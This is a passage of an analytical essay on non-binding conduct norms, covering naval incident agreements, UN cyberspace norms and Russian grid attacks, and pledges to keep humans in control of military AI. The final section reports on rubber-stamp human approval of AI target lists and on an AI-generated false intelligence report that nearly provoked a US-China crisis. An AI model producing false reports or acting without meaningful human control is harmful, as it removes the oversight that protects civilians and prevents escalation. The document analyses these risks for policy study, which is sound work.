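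In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreed channel. In Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalls that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" and that the Soviets complied. American officers found the Soviets eager to make amends at the next review. One member of the American delegation thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because no other Soviet service dealt so directly with its American counterpart. If so, the navy had its own reputation to protect, separate from its government's. Nearly all of this evidence comes from American participants, who had reason to remember their diplomacy as effective.

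The rules worked less well when the two governments disagreed about where ships could sail. In 1988 Soviet warships bumped American ships that were exercising a right of passage through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The 1972 agreement covered only the high seas, and the Soviets wanted the Americans out. The two governments then negotiated a common interpretation of the law on passage.

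Russia's behaviour worsened again after it seized Crimea in 2014. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. The US and Russian navies still met that July to discuss such cases, but their binding agreement did not ensure that they met every year. As of March 2023 they had last consulted in May 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023).

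### The code of 2014

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) came out of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting of the region's navies. An earlier version was voluntary and left any dispute to the states concerned. The symposium adopted the present version, which is expressly not legally binding, in Qingdao, China, in April 2014. It sets out signals and manoeuvres for naval ships and aircraft that meet unexpectedly, and lists actions that a prudent commander avoids, such as pointing guns or fire-control radar at another ship.

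The code does not apply to coast guards or to China's maritime militia, which consists largely of fishing boats acting under state direction. It also doesn't settle who owns disputed islands and waters. These gaps matter because much of the friction in the South China Sea involves coast guards and militia in waters that several states claim. In November 2014 China and the United States agreed on separate rules for their own forces, and a year later they added rules for encounters between aircraft. Anthony and colleagues still considered these air encounters an unresolved problem in 2023.

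Some encounters since then have broken the spirit of the code, if not its wording. The US Navy said a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* near a disputed reef in September 2018. In December 2022 a Chinese navy fighter flew within 20 feet of an American aircraft over the South China Sea. The Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. The count comes from one side, and Beijing blames the Americans for flying so close to China. American officials reported fewer risky intercepts after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023. The code had not changed, so the drop suggests that Chinese pilots had been following a policy their leaders could relax.

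Philippine crews have faced rougher treatment, much of it from forces the code does not cover. In June 2024 Chinese coast guard crews carrying knives and axes confronted Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. Two months later Chinese air force planes dropped flares in the path of a Philippine military aircraft over Scarborough Shoal. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard ship near the same shoal while both chased a Philippine coast guard vessel. China says the Filipinos were trespassing. The Chinese captains surely did not want to hit each other, but they accepted that risk to drive the Filipinos away.

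### Avoiding an accident and giving up an advantage

In an accidental collision, both navies lose ships and perhaps sailors, and neither gains anything. Neither navy is therefore tempted to break a rule that tells captains which way to turn. Under the compliance condition, such a rule is easy to keep even without legal force, provided that everyone knows it.

Harassment is different because a state can gain from it. Redden and Saunders argue that China disturbs American surveillance ships and aircraft to make their missions more costly and dangerous, so that the United States will send fewer. Most of these encounters take place in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls natural resources. The United States holds that foreign militaries may operate freely there, but China regards their surveillance as hostile and illegal.

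In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships directed by government vessels tried to snag the underwater listening cable of the USNS *Impeccable*. When that failed, they stopped in front of the American ship and forced it to make an emergency halt. Redden and Saunders compare such conduct to what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". Such conduct works because it is dangerous, so appeals to a common interest in safety don't address the reason for it. A Chinese officer told his American counterparts that his side cared about the safety of its people but cared more about national security.

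The Soviets had also deliberately harassed American ships in the 1960s. They had more reason to stop than China did in 2012, because their own surveillance ships could be harassed in the same way and a clash with the United States could lead to nuclear war. Chinese leaders saw less danger of escalation, and American commanders had few good ways to respond in kind. Harassing Chinese ships elsewhere would undermine the freedom of navigation that the Americans were trying to defend.

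Redden and Saunders expected China's interests to shift over the following 10 to 15 years, as its navy sailed farther from home and began to rely on the same freedom. China's navy has since expanded greatly, and its ships now visit European waters. But the Pentagon's figures for 2021 to 2023 show an increase in risky intercepts. China may not have to behave the same way everywhere, because its navy can act professionally in distant waters, as it did on anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden, while still harassing foreign forces near its own coast.

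### The talks that Beijing suspended

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded with unprecedented military exercises around the island. On 5 August it also cancelled talks between senior Chinese and US commanders, talks between the two countries' defence officials, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. China and the United States had signed that agreement in 1998 so that their officers could discuss safety at sea and in the air.

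These talks were largely meant to prevent misunderstandings between forces operating near each other, and China stopped them just as it sent more ships and aircraft into the area. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular military talks resumed only after Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023, and the maritime safety group met again in April 2024.

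China had treated the channel differently in 2001. That April, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Other military contacts stopped for more than a year, but officials held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement in September 2001.

The suspension of 2022 probably reflects the same difference in incentives as the harassment. If Washington fears an accident more than Beijing does, Beijing can use the talks as leverage and suspend them in protest. A worried adversary may also be more cautious, which would make silence useful in a crisis. Hotlines have the same weakness because they work only if the other side answers. Anthony and colleagues report that the hotlines set up between China and its South East Asian neighbours in 2016 have played no major role in the many incidents since.

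### Whether an agreement with China would work

Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer who advised on the 1998 agreement, argues that signing a version of the US-Soviet agreement with China would be "a recipe for disaster". He objects that it would cover only naval and air forces, while civilian agencies and fishing boats carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. He also argues that the Soviet Union and the United States both wanted free access to the oceans, whereas the United States and China interpret the law of the sea in irreconcilable ways. In his view, China has broken promises to its neighbours, and the international collision regulations already cover how captains should behave. He also fears that an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's prestige by treating it as an equal.

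Pedrozo's argument about prestige is weaker now. He pointed out that the United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China none, but China now has carriers and the world's largest navy by number of ships. His point about civilian vessels is still strong. The Soviet protocol of 1973 protected merchant ships from mock attacks but didn't regulate their conduct, so it doesn't address his point.

Supporters of an agreement reply that the existing understandings are too loose. After the *Decatur* incident, Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* proposed making them binding, which would force the two governments to confront their different readings of the terms. The *Decatur* had met a Chinese warship, so an agreement between navies would have applied. The Soviet record also suggests that regular meetings between officers can end particular practices even while their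 governments remain hostile.

Redden and Saunders take a position between the two. Like Pedrozo, they think the existing rules are adequate, and they attribute the incidents to China's motives for ignoring them. If they are right, a binding agreement could still help two captains who meet by surprise and want to avoid each other. It would do much less for a surveillance ship that a Chinese captain has orders to drive away, unless China, like the Soviet navy, had something to lose if the agreement collapsed.

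## The United Nations norms for state conduct in cyberspace

States have adopted non-binding rules for their conduct toward one another in cyberspace, including one against damaging the systems that supply the public with power, water and communications. Violations can be harder to attribute than those at sea, where warships can usually identify each other by sight. After a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, the victim may need weeks to work out what happened, and other governments may take years to say publicly who did it.

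### The eleven norms of 2015

In June 2015, officials from 20 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain but not Ukraine, agreed on eleven "voluntary, non-binding norms" in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Under six of them, states should protect their own critical infrastructure, help other states whose infrastructure is under attack, encourage people to report software flaws, keep digital products free of hidden functions, respect human rights online, and cooperate against criminals and terrorists. Under two more, states should cooperate in general and weigh all the evidence before reacting to an incident.

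The other three norms restrain states more directly. A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. It should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, or use its own teams for attacks. It should not "conduct or knowingly support" activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. According to *The 2015 GGE Report*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the United States wanted the rules on critical infrastructure and got them into the text.

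On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237. According to a draft United Nations report (2021), member states agreed by consensus in the resolution "to be guided in their use of ICTs" (information and communications technologies) by the experts' report. *Submission of Australia’s independent expert* (Weaver, 2020) therefore treats the norms as endorsed by every UN member.

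The infrastructure rule covers only activity "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law", a condition missing from the version in the report's own summary. The experts also wrote that the norms do not limit action that international law otherwise permits. They did not define critical infrastructure, but invited states to share their own lists. A government that damages a rival's power grid can therefore argue that the attack was lawful or that the grid was not critical infrastructure, though so far accused governments have usually denied doing it instead.

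### Five attacks and the time Britain took to name Russia

On the day the General Assembly adopted its resolution, intruders took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened the circuit breakers. A year later, purpose-built malware disconnected a substation near Kyiv.

NotPetya followed in June 2017. It spread through an update to Ukrainian tax software and looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but it had no working way to unlock them. It passed from Ukrainian offices into the networks of multinational companies. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, later confirmed an official estimate of more than $10 billion in losses worldwide.

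On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers wiped the memory of modems on a satellite network belonging to the American company Viasat. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. A Ukrainian official described a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had used the satellite links only as a backup.

In December 2025, attackers tried to disrupt communication between renewable energy plants and grid operators in Poland and to deploy data-wiping malware, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

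Ukraine blamed Russia for the first blackout and for NotPetya within days, but other governments took longer. Britain has formally accused Russia of all five attacks, so its announcements give a consistent measure of the delay.

| Attack | Effect | Time until Britain formally blamed Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 23 December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | 50 months |
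| Ukrainian grid, 17 December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv without power for about an hour | 38 months |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | More than $10 billion in damage worldwide | Nearly 8 months |
| Viasat, 24 February 2022 | Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe offline | 2.5 months |
| Polish grid, December 2025 | No widespread disruption | About 7 months |

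The United States blamed Russia for NotPetya on the same day as Britain, and the EU and the United States joined Britain over Viasat.

These accusations did Russia little measurable harm. In March 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, partly over NotPetya, but it had already sanctioned the GRU in 2016 for interfering in the American election. In July 2020 the EU sanctioned the GRU unit it held responsible for NotPetya and the two Ukrainian blackouts. That October US prosecutors charged six officers of the unit, which security researchers call Sandworm, over the same attacks and others, according to The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion*. None of the six has stood trial. Governments announced no separate penalty when they blamed Russia for the Viasat attack, and by then any such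 penalty would have been small compared with the sanctions for the invasion. Russia may have suffered more from distrust, as Blandford's argument about security commitments implies, but distrust over cyberattacks is hard to separate from distrust over Crimea.

### What slow attribution does to reputational cost

The worked example from the theory section shows why delay matters. There, a government that broke the rule lost 8 in present value if the others stopped complying the next year. Suppose instead that the others keep complying until they are sure who did it. If their response starts in the third year after the breach, the discount factor of 0.8 reduces the loss to 5.12. A mild crisis with a temptation of 6 is then enough for the government to break the rule, though it would not be if the others responded the next year.

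Delay also lets the violator repeat the breach. In a quiet year the temptation is only 2, but a government that breaks the rule every year and meets no response until the fourth gains 5.90 in present value and then loses 4.10, so the compliance condition fails even without a crisis. If other governments are unsure enough to impose only half the penalty, a response that starts in the second year is too late, because the violator gains 3.60 and loses 3.20.

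These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and Ukraine's case fits them imperfectly because it had little doubt about who was attacking it. But Ukraine could do little to Russia by breaking the norms itself. Most of the damage to Russia's reputation had to come from governments that were not the main target, and those governments took years to act.

Part of the delay is technical, because attackers route their traffic through other countries and imitate one another's tools. When Sandworm attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, it planted traces that pointed to North Korea. In the Polish case, the security company ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence in January 2026, but Britain and the EU later blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

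Governments also choose to delay naming a culprit, because doing so may reveal how they identified it and will lead people to expect a response. Western governments had already broken with Russia by May 2022, when they blamed it for the Viasat attack 75 days after it happened. Other governments name nobody, as when the United Arab Emirates announced in August 2026 that it had stopped a campaign against its aviation, energy and education sectors. *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (The National, 2026) suggests that this omission was probably not an oversight, given how legally awkward an accusation can be.

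The 2015 norms give an accused state some help. The experts said that accusations "should be substantiated", and that tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to blame that state. Both cautions are sensible when attackers plant false clues. But a government whose best evidence is a secret intercept cannot publish it without losing the source, so the accused state can always reply that the accusation is unproven.

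After NotPetya, the weak response mattered more than the delay in attribution. Britain and the United States blamed Russia for the attack within eight months, soon enough to deter a repeat if the penalty had been heavy.

### The US–China pledge on commercial espionage

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a narrower promise. Neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through computer networks to give its companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies made the same promise that November.

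Chinese intrusions into company networks fell, but the American security company FireEye dated the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China, and counted about 60 network compromises in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. It linked the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, publicity about Chinese hacking, and American pressure, which included criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, so some of the fall may reflect a shift from military hackers who were easy to detect to more careful ones at the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. CrowdStrike, a rival security company, reported that Chinese hackers tried to break into an American company the day after the pledge was announced.

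The pledge seems to owe much to the threat of sanctions. In August 2015 American newspapers reported that Washington was preparing them against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. A senior Chinese official flew to Washington in September to negotiate, and the two presidents announced the agreement later that month. China was avoiding an immediate and visible penalty, which is easier to weigh than a slow loss of trust.

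The restraint did not last. In November 2018, with the two countries in a trade war, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men, who they said worked with China's Ministry of State Security, over a hacking campaign that had reached more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. China denied the allegations. The trade war had left Beijing with less to gain from American goodwill, but much of the alleged hacking predated the trade war, and some began before the pledge.

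A later campaign attributed to China exposed a gap in the infrastructure norm. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport operators, in some cases at least five years earlier. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied this as well. If the agencies are right, the intruders had not yet damaged anything and so had arguably not broken the norm. As with the test sites the Soviet Union kept ready during the nuclear moratorium, the preparation is allowed but makes a later breach quicker.

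### Whether a peacetime norm governed these attacks

One defence of the norms is that states wrote them for peacetime, while the law of armed conflict decides what an army may attack in war. On this view, that law applied in Ukraine, where Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and fighting had begun in the east. The 2015 experts noted the law's principles, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians and keeping civilian harm in proportion. An army may lawfully disable a power line or satellite link that serves enemy forces, and such an attack would not break the infrastructure norm, which forbids only unlawful damage.

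This defence works best for Viasat, whose network the Ukrainian army did use. It is weaker for the blackout of December 2015, which hit civilian customers far from the front and brought no obvious military advantage. The National places that blackout in the gravest legal category, an armed attack that entitles the victim to use force in self-defence, but no Western government treated a six-hour power cut that way. The defence is also weaker for NotPetya, which spread to any vulnerable computer it could reach, including many in countries at peace with Russia, and for the 2025 case in Poland, which was not at war with Russia.

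Russia has not used the defence anyway. It denies responsibility, so these cases look more like quiet breaches than attempts to reinterpret the rule.

### Why Russia did less than many expected in 2022

Before the invasion, many analysts expected Russian hackers to black out Ukraine's cities or launch another NotPetya against the West. Neither happened, and some observers saw this as restraint. Their best evidence is a June 2022 Microsoft report that Russian hackers had aimed destructive attacks at 48 Ukrainian agencies and companies but had been careful to confine their data-wiping software to particular networks inside Ukraine. NotPetya, by contrast, had spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Still, fear of a clash with NATO would have produced the same caution without any norm.

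Failed attacks and limited capacity explain some of the rest. In April 2022 Sandworm tried to cut off part of Ukraine's grid with an updated version of its 2016 malware. Ukrainian defenders and ESET stopped the attack, which a Ukrainian official said could have left two million people without power. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, found that Russia's destructive cyberattacks peaked in the first weeks of the war and that it could not keep up the pace. Such attacks can take months to prepare, and each tends to use up access the hackers gained earlier.

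The failed attack in April also supports the third explanation, good defence. Ukraine had eight years of practice, had moved government data to servers abroad, and had received help from American officials and companies. Microsoft stressed this explanation, but it was also selling the kind of protection it credited.

Respect for the infrastructure norm is the least likely explanation. In October 2022 Sandworm caused another power cut, according to the security company Mandiant, while Russian missiles were hitting energy facilities across the country. Russia had carried out 5,796 strikes on the grid by February 2026, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. In the worst part of that winter, conventional power stations could supply only 10.5 to 12 gigawatts of an estimated peak demand of about 18. A government willing to bomb power stations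 has no evident reason to respect a voluntary rule against hacking them, and Russia may have found that missiles did more damage.

### Diplomacy and conduct up to late 2026

The diplomatic process has continued after states stopped showing the restraint it asks for. After two decades of temporary groups, states agreed by consensus on 11 July 2025 to create a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, hopes that states will use it to call out violations of the norms. But the forum takes all its decisions by consensus (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*), so an accused state can block any finding against itself.

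The forum held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists state proxies among the delegates' main concerns. Several delegations said the line between governments, criminals and "hacktivists" (politically motivated hackers who may or may not take orders) was blurring. A state that works through such groups can more plausibly deny involvement.

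Many of the people who could help test such denials were absent. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that governments had blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part, with Russia objecting to 43. The blocked organisations included security companies and research groups. Any one government can block an organisation without giving a reason.

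Governments also disagree about whether the rules should become legally binding. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) wants the forum to discuss binding agreements, while most Western states, led by the United States, prefer voluntary norms, as Kommersant reported in July. In October 2026, Russia proposed a resolution favouring a binding treaty in the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, France replied that Russia's actions were incompatible with the principles it defended there, and Russia called the accusations unfounded.

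The attacks have continued. In September 2025 Sandworm destroyed data at a Ukrainian grain company after a two-month intrusion, according to ESET's account in The Insider. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of attacks on Western water facilities, factories and food companies since 2022. These attacks burst pipes, spoiled food and started fires. The label "Russia-linked" leaves open whether the Russian state ordered them, but the norm also forbids a state to knowingly support such attacks.

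On 2 December 2026, pro-Russian hacktivists replaced the home page of Kyiv's electricity distributor with a propaganda image. Residents relied on the site to cope with blackouts from Russian strikes, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*. The Global Mechanism's working groups, including one on threats to critical infrastructure, were due to meet five days later.

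## Pledges to keep humans in control of military AI

After a cyberattack, the victim may not know who caused the damage. By contrast, when a drone destroys a truck, both sides usually know whose drone it was, but only the army that launched it knows whether a person chose the target. Since 2023, governments have made several public promises about the part people must play in such decisions when militaries use AI. The promises cover weapons that can find and attack targets on their own, as well as decision-support systems, which are software that sorts intelligence and suggests targets to officers.

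### What governments have promised

The United States unveiled a political declaration on military AI at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that November. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, print the revised text with a commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop the declaration. It contains ten measures, none of which requires a person to approve an attack. Endorsing states promise to take steps such as legal reviews of their systems, have senior officials oversee the most dangerous ones, test them rigorously, and have safeguards such as a way to switch off a system that goes wrong. They also promise to train operators well enough to resist automation bias, the habit of approving whatever a machine recommends.

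The declaration's first version called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The revision dropped this provision, as Kahn (2024) points out in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China and Russia were not among them.

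The meeting in The Hague was the first of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 countries endorsed its "Call to Action", and 61 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024. One of the Blueprint's principles is that humans remain responsible and accountable for military AI, according to Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024). China did not endorse the Blueprint. Carnegie Council reports that China had endorsed the earlier Call to Action, but Reuters later reported that it had endorsed neither document.

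Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the outcome document on 5 February 2026, and that the United States and China did not (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). Others signed later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, including Ukraine. Some delegates blamed uncertainty about relations between Washington and its allies. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the text was not binding.

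The policies were fairly vague. Under the A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026), decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, but the degree of human involvement should be "appropriate" to the operational context and other factors. A commander under attack could argue that the context now called for less involvement. Unlike Britain's strict 1939 formula on bombing, the text would let a signatory take people out of many decisions without abandoning its promise.

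### Two understandings between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have also made promises directly to each other. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary also included this point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before.

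The accord covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could let AI watch for incoming missiles, judge whether a warning is real and recommend a response, as long as a person makes the final choice. The Los Angeles Times therefore overstates the accord by describing it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The second understanding is less clear. Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the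 Trump administration's name for AI. The first wording would require a person to take part in every drone strike, while under the second it might be enough for a person to order the campaign.

The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Chinese state media reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Udinmwen, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), observed that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A minister from one government has described the rule on television, in two versions, and the other government has not publicly accepted the military part. The rule barely counts as a conduct norm, and no outsider could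 say what would breach it.

### The word "negotiate" in Geneva

Diplomats in Geneva were arguing over a treaty on autonomous weapons at a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention decide by consensus. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Early on 21 November, the day after Bessent's interview, the members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Turkish channel Anews.

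Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened even though a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol. By about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by half past three. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and part of his account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. But an Associated Press report carried by WFTV describes the same outcome and also says Russia led the obstruction. According to that report, both Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing such weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding agreement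 was still possible.

| Instrument | Human role | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Trained users and senior oversight | Led it | No | No |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Humans responsible and accountable | Yes | No | No |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Not involved |
| A Coruña text, 2026 | "Appropriate" human involvement | No | No | No |
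| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | A person involved, at least in "major" actions | Yes, according to Bessent | Only a general statement on human control | Not involved |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | To be settled by 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The clearest rule in the table covers nuclear weapons, where governments least want to hand the decision to AI. Kahn called a nuclear commitment a potential "easy win" because American policy already required human involvement and Britain and France followed the same practice. Those three governments would have had to change little to meet it.

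### Why a crisis makes the human expensive

In peacetime an army loses little by having a person check each target, but in a war the other side may shoot first while the person is checking. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson makes the same point about armies in general, arguing that battlefield pressure rewards speed while diplomacy depends on slow consensus.

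Jamming increases the disadvantage of keeping a human in control. Most small drones rely on radio to send video to a pilot and receive steering commands. If the enemy jams the signal, the pilot loses the drone, often in the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strongest. A drone that can lock on to a target and finish the attack alone does not need the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army that promised to keep a pilot in control until impact would therefore lose most of its hits under jamming, but almost none otherwise.

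Armies have another way around jamming. Both Russia and Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and which radio jamming cannot block. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Jamming therefore makes human control harder but not impossible, and an army that used cables to keep its pilots in control would give some evidence that it valued the rule.

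Fear of the opponent may matter more than speed or jamming. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible limits but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. In the worked example, a suspicion of about 11% was enough to make a badly exposed government break the rule first. A government can easily become that suspicious of a rival's software, and it has few ways to check whether the suspicion is right.

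### A breach that leaves no trace

The same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, depending on a software setting. Its wreckage may show that it could choose its own target, but not whether it did, and the army that launched it keeps the records. Under the Political Declaration, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its systems, but Steene and Jenks stress that this does not extend to anyone outside its defence establishment.

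Approval can also become a formality. Suppose an officer receives a list of targets and approves each one after a few seconds. Because a person has approved every attack, a government could honestly report that it keeps humans in control, even though the officer has in effect left the choice to the machine. The promise to train operators against automation bias addresses this problem, but outsiders cannot check how carefully an operator reviewed each target.

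Some breaches would leave signs. If an army attacked with more drones at once than it had pilots, or kept hitting moving targets while jammers blocked every frequency, its enemy could infer that some drones were operating without human control. Soldiers also talk to journalists. But such evidence comes late and is easy to dispute. The chance of discovery is probably well below the 75% needed for a mild crisis in the worked example.

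A state that keeps people in control of its military AI cannot prove it, so it gains little trust by complying. Its rivals may wrongly believe it has removed its human operators and remove their own in response.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

The wars of the 2020s have put human approval under the kind of pressure the pledges were supposed to withstand. They show a good deal about how armies use AI, but no one has established that any of the pledges was breached in them.

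Drones in Ukraine are well documented as completing attacks after a pilot has picked the target, much as older guided missiles do. Evidence that drones have selected targets themselves is thinner. In October 2023 a Ukrainian manufacturer told *New Scientist* that its Saker Scout drones had done so on a small scale, but nobody has independently confirmed this. Three years later, the Associated Press reported from Geneva that wide deployment had not happened, and cited activists as saying that armed drones had struck independently in a few cases. Even if the manufacturer's claim is true, Ukraine probably broke no promise, because it endorsed the Seoul and A Coruña texts later and neither clearly forbids such attacks. Russia had not joined any pledge that it could have broken.

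The dispute over Gaza concerns software that suggests targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, human approval of the attacks was little check on them. Israel had endorsed none of the pledges, as Carnegie Council noted that September, so its conduct must be judged by the laws of war, which apply whatever tools it uses.

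The United States is the most useful test, because it led the Political Declaration and then went to war. In late February 2026, American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of a large bombing campaign. Pearson writes that the strike reportedly relied on detailed intelligence and real-time analysis of his location. That would show AI speeding up the search for a target, which the declaration allows. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI tools were cutting tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His statement is a sort of public wartime commitment, but outsiders cannot check it.

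In the most alarming episode of that campaign, which involved no weapon, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication. Whatever the details, a rule that a person must order an attack would have given little protection, because a person who acts on a false report is still in control in the sense the pledges require.

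### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 the US government had a similar argument with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had held a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and the military used Claude on classified networks. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved.

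Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop the exceptions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, refused. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that using them would endanger American soldiers and civilians. The department replied that it had no interest in doing either of the things Anthropic feared. It argued that the law and its own policies already set the limits, and that a private company should not be able to veto a lawful operation, especially in an emergency when commanders had no time to argue over contract terms.

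On the day of the deadline Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. That night Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the department and said it preserved human responsibility for the use of force. The bombing of Iran began the next day, and American newspapers reported that the forces involved were still using Claude, since the military had six months to replace it.

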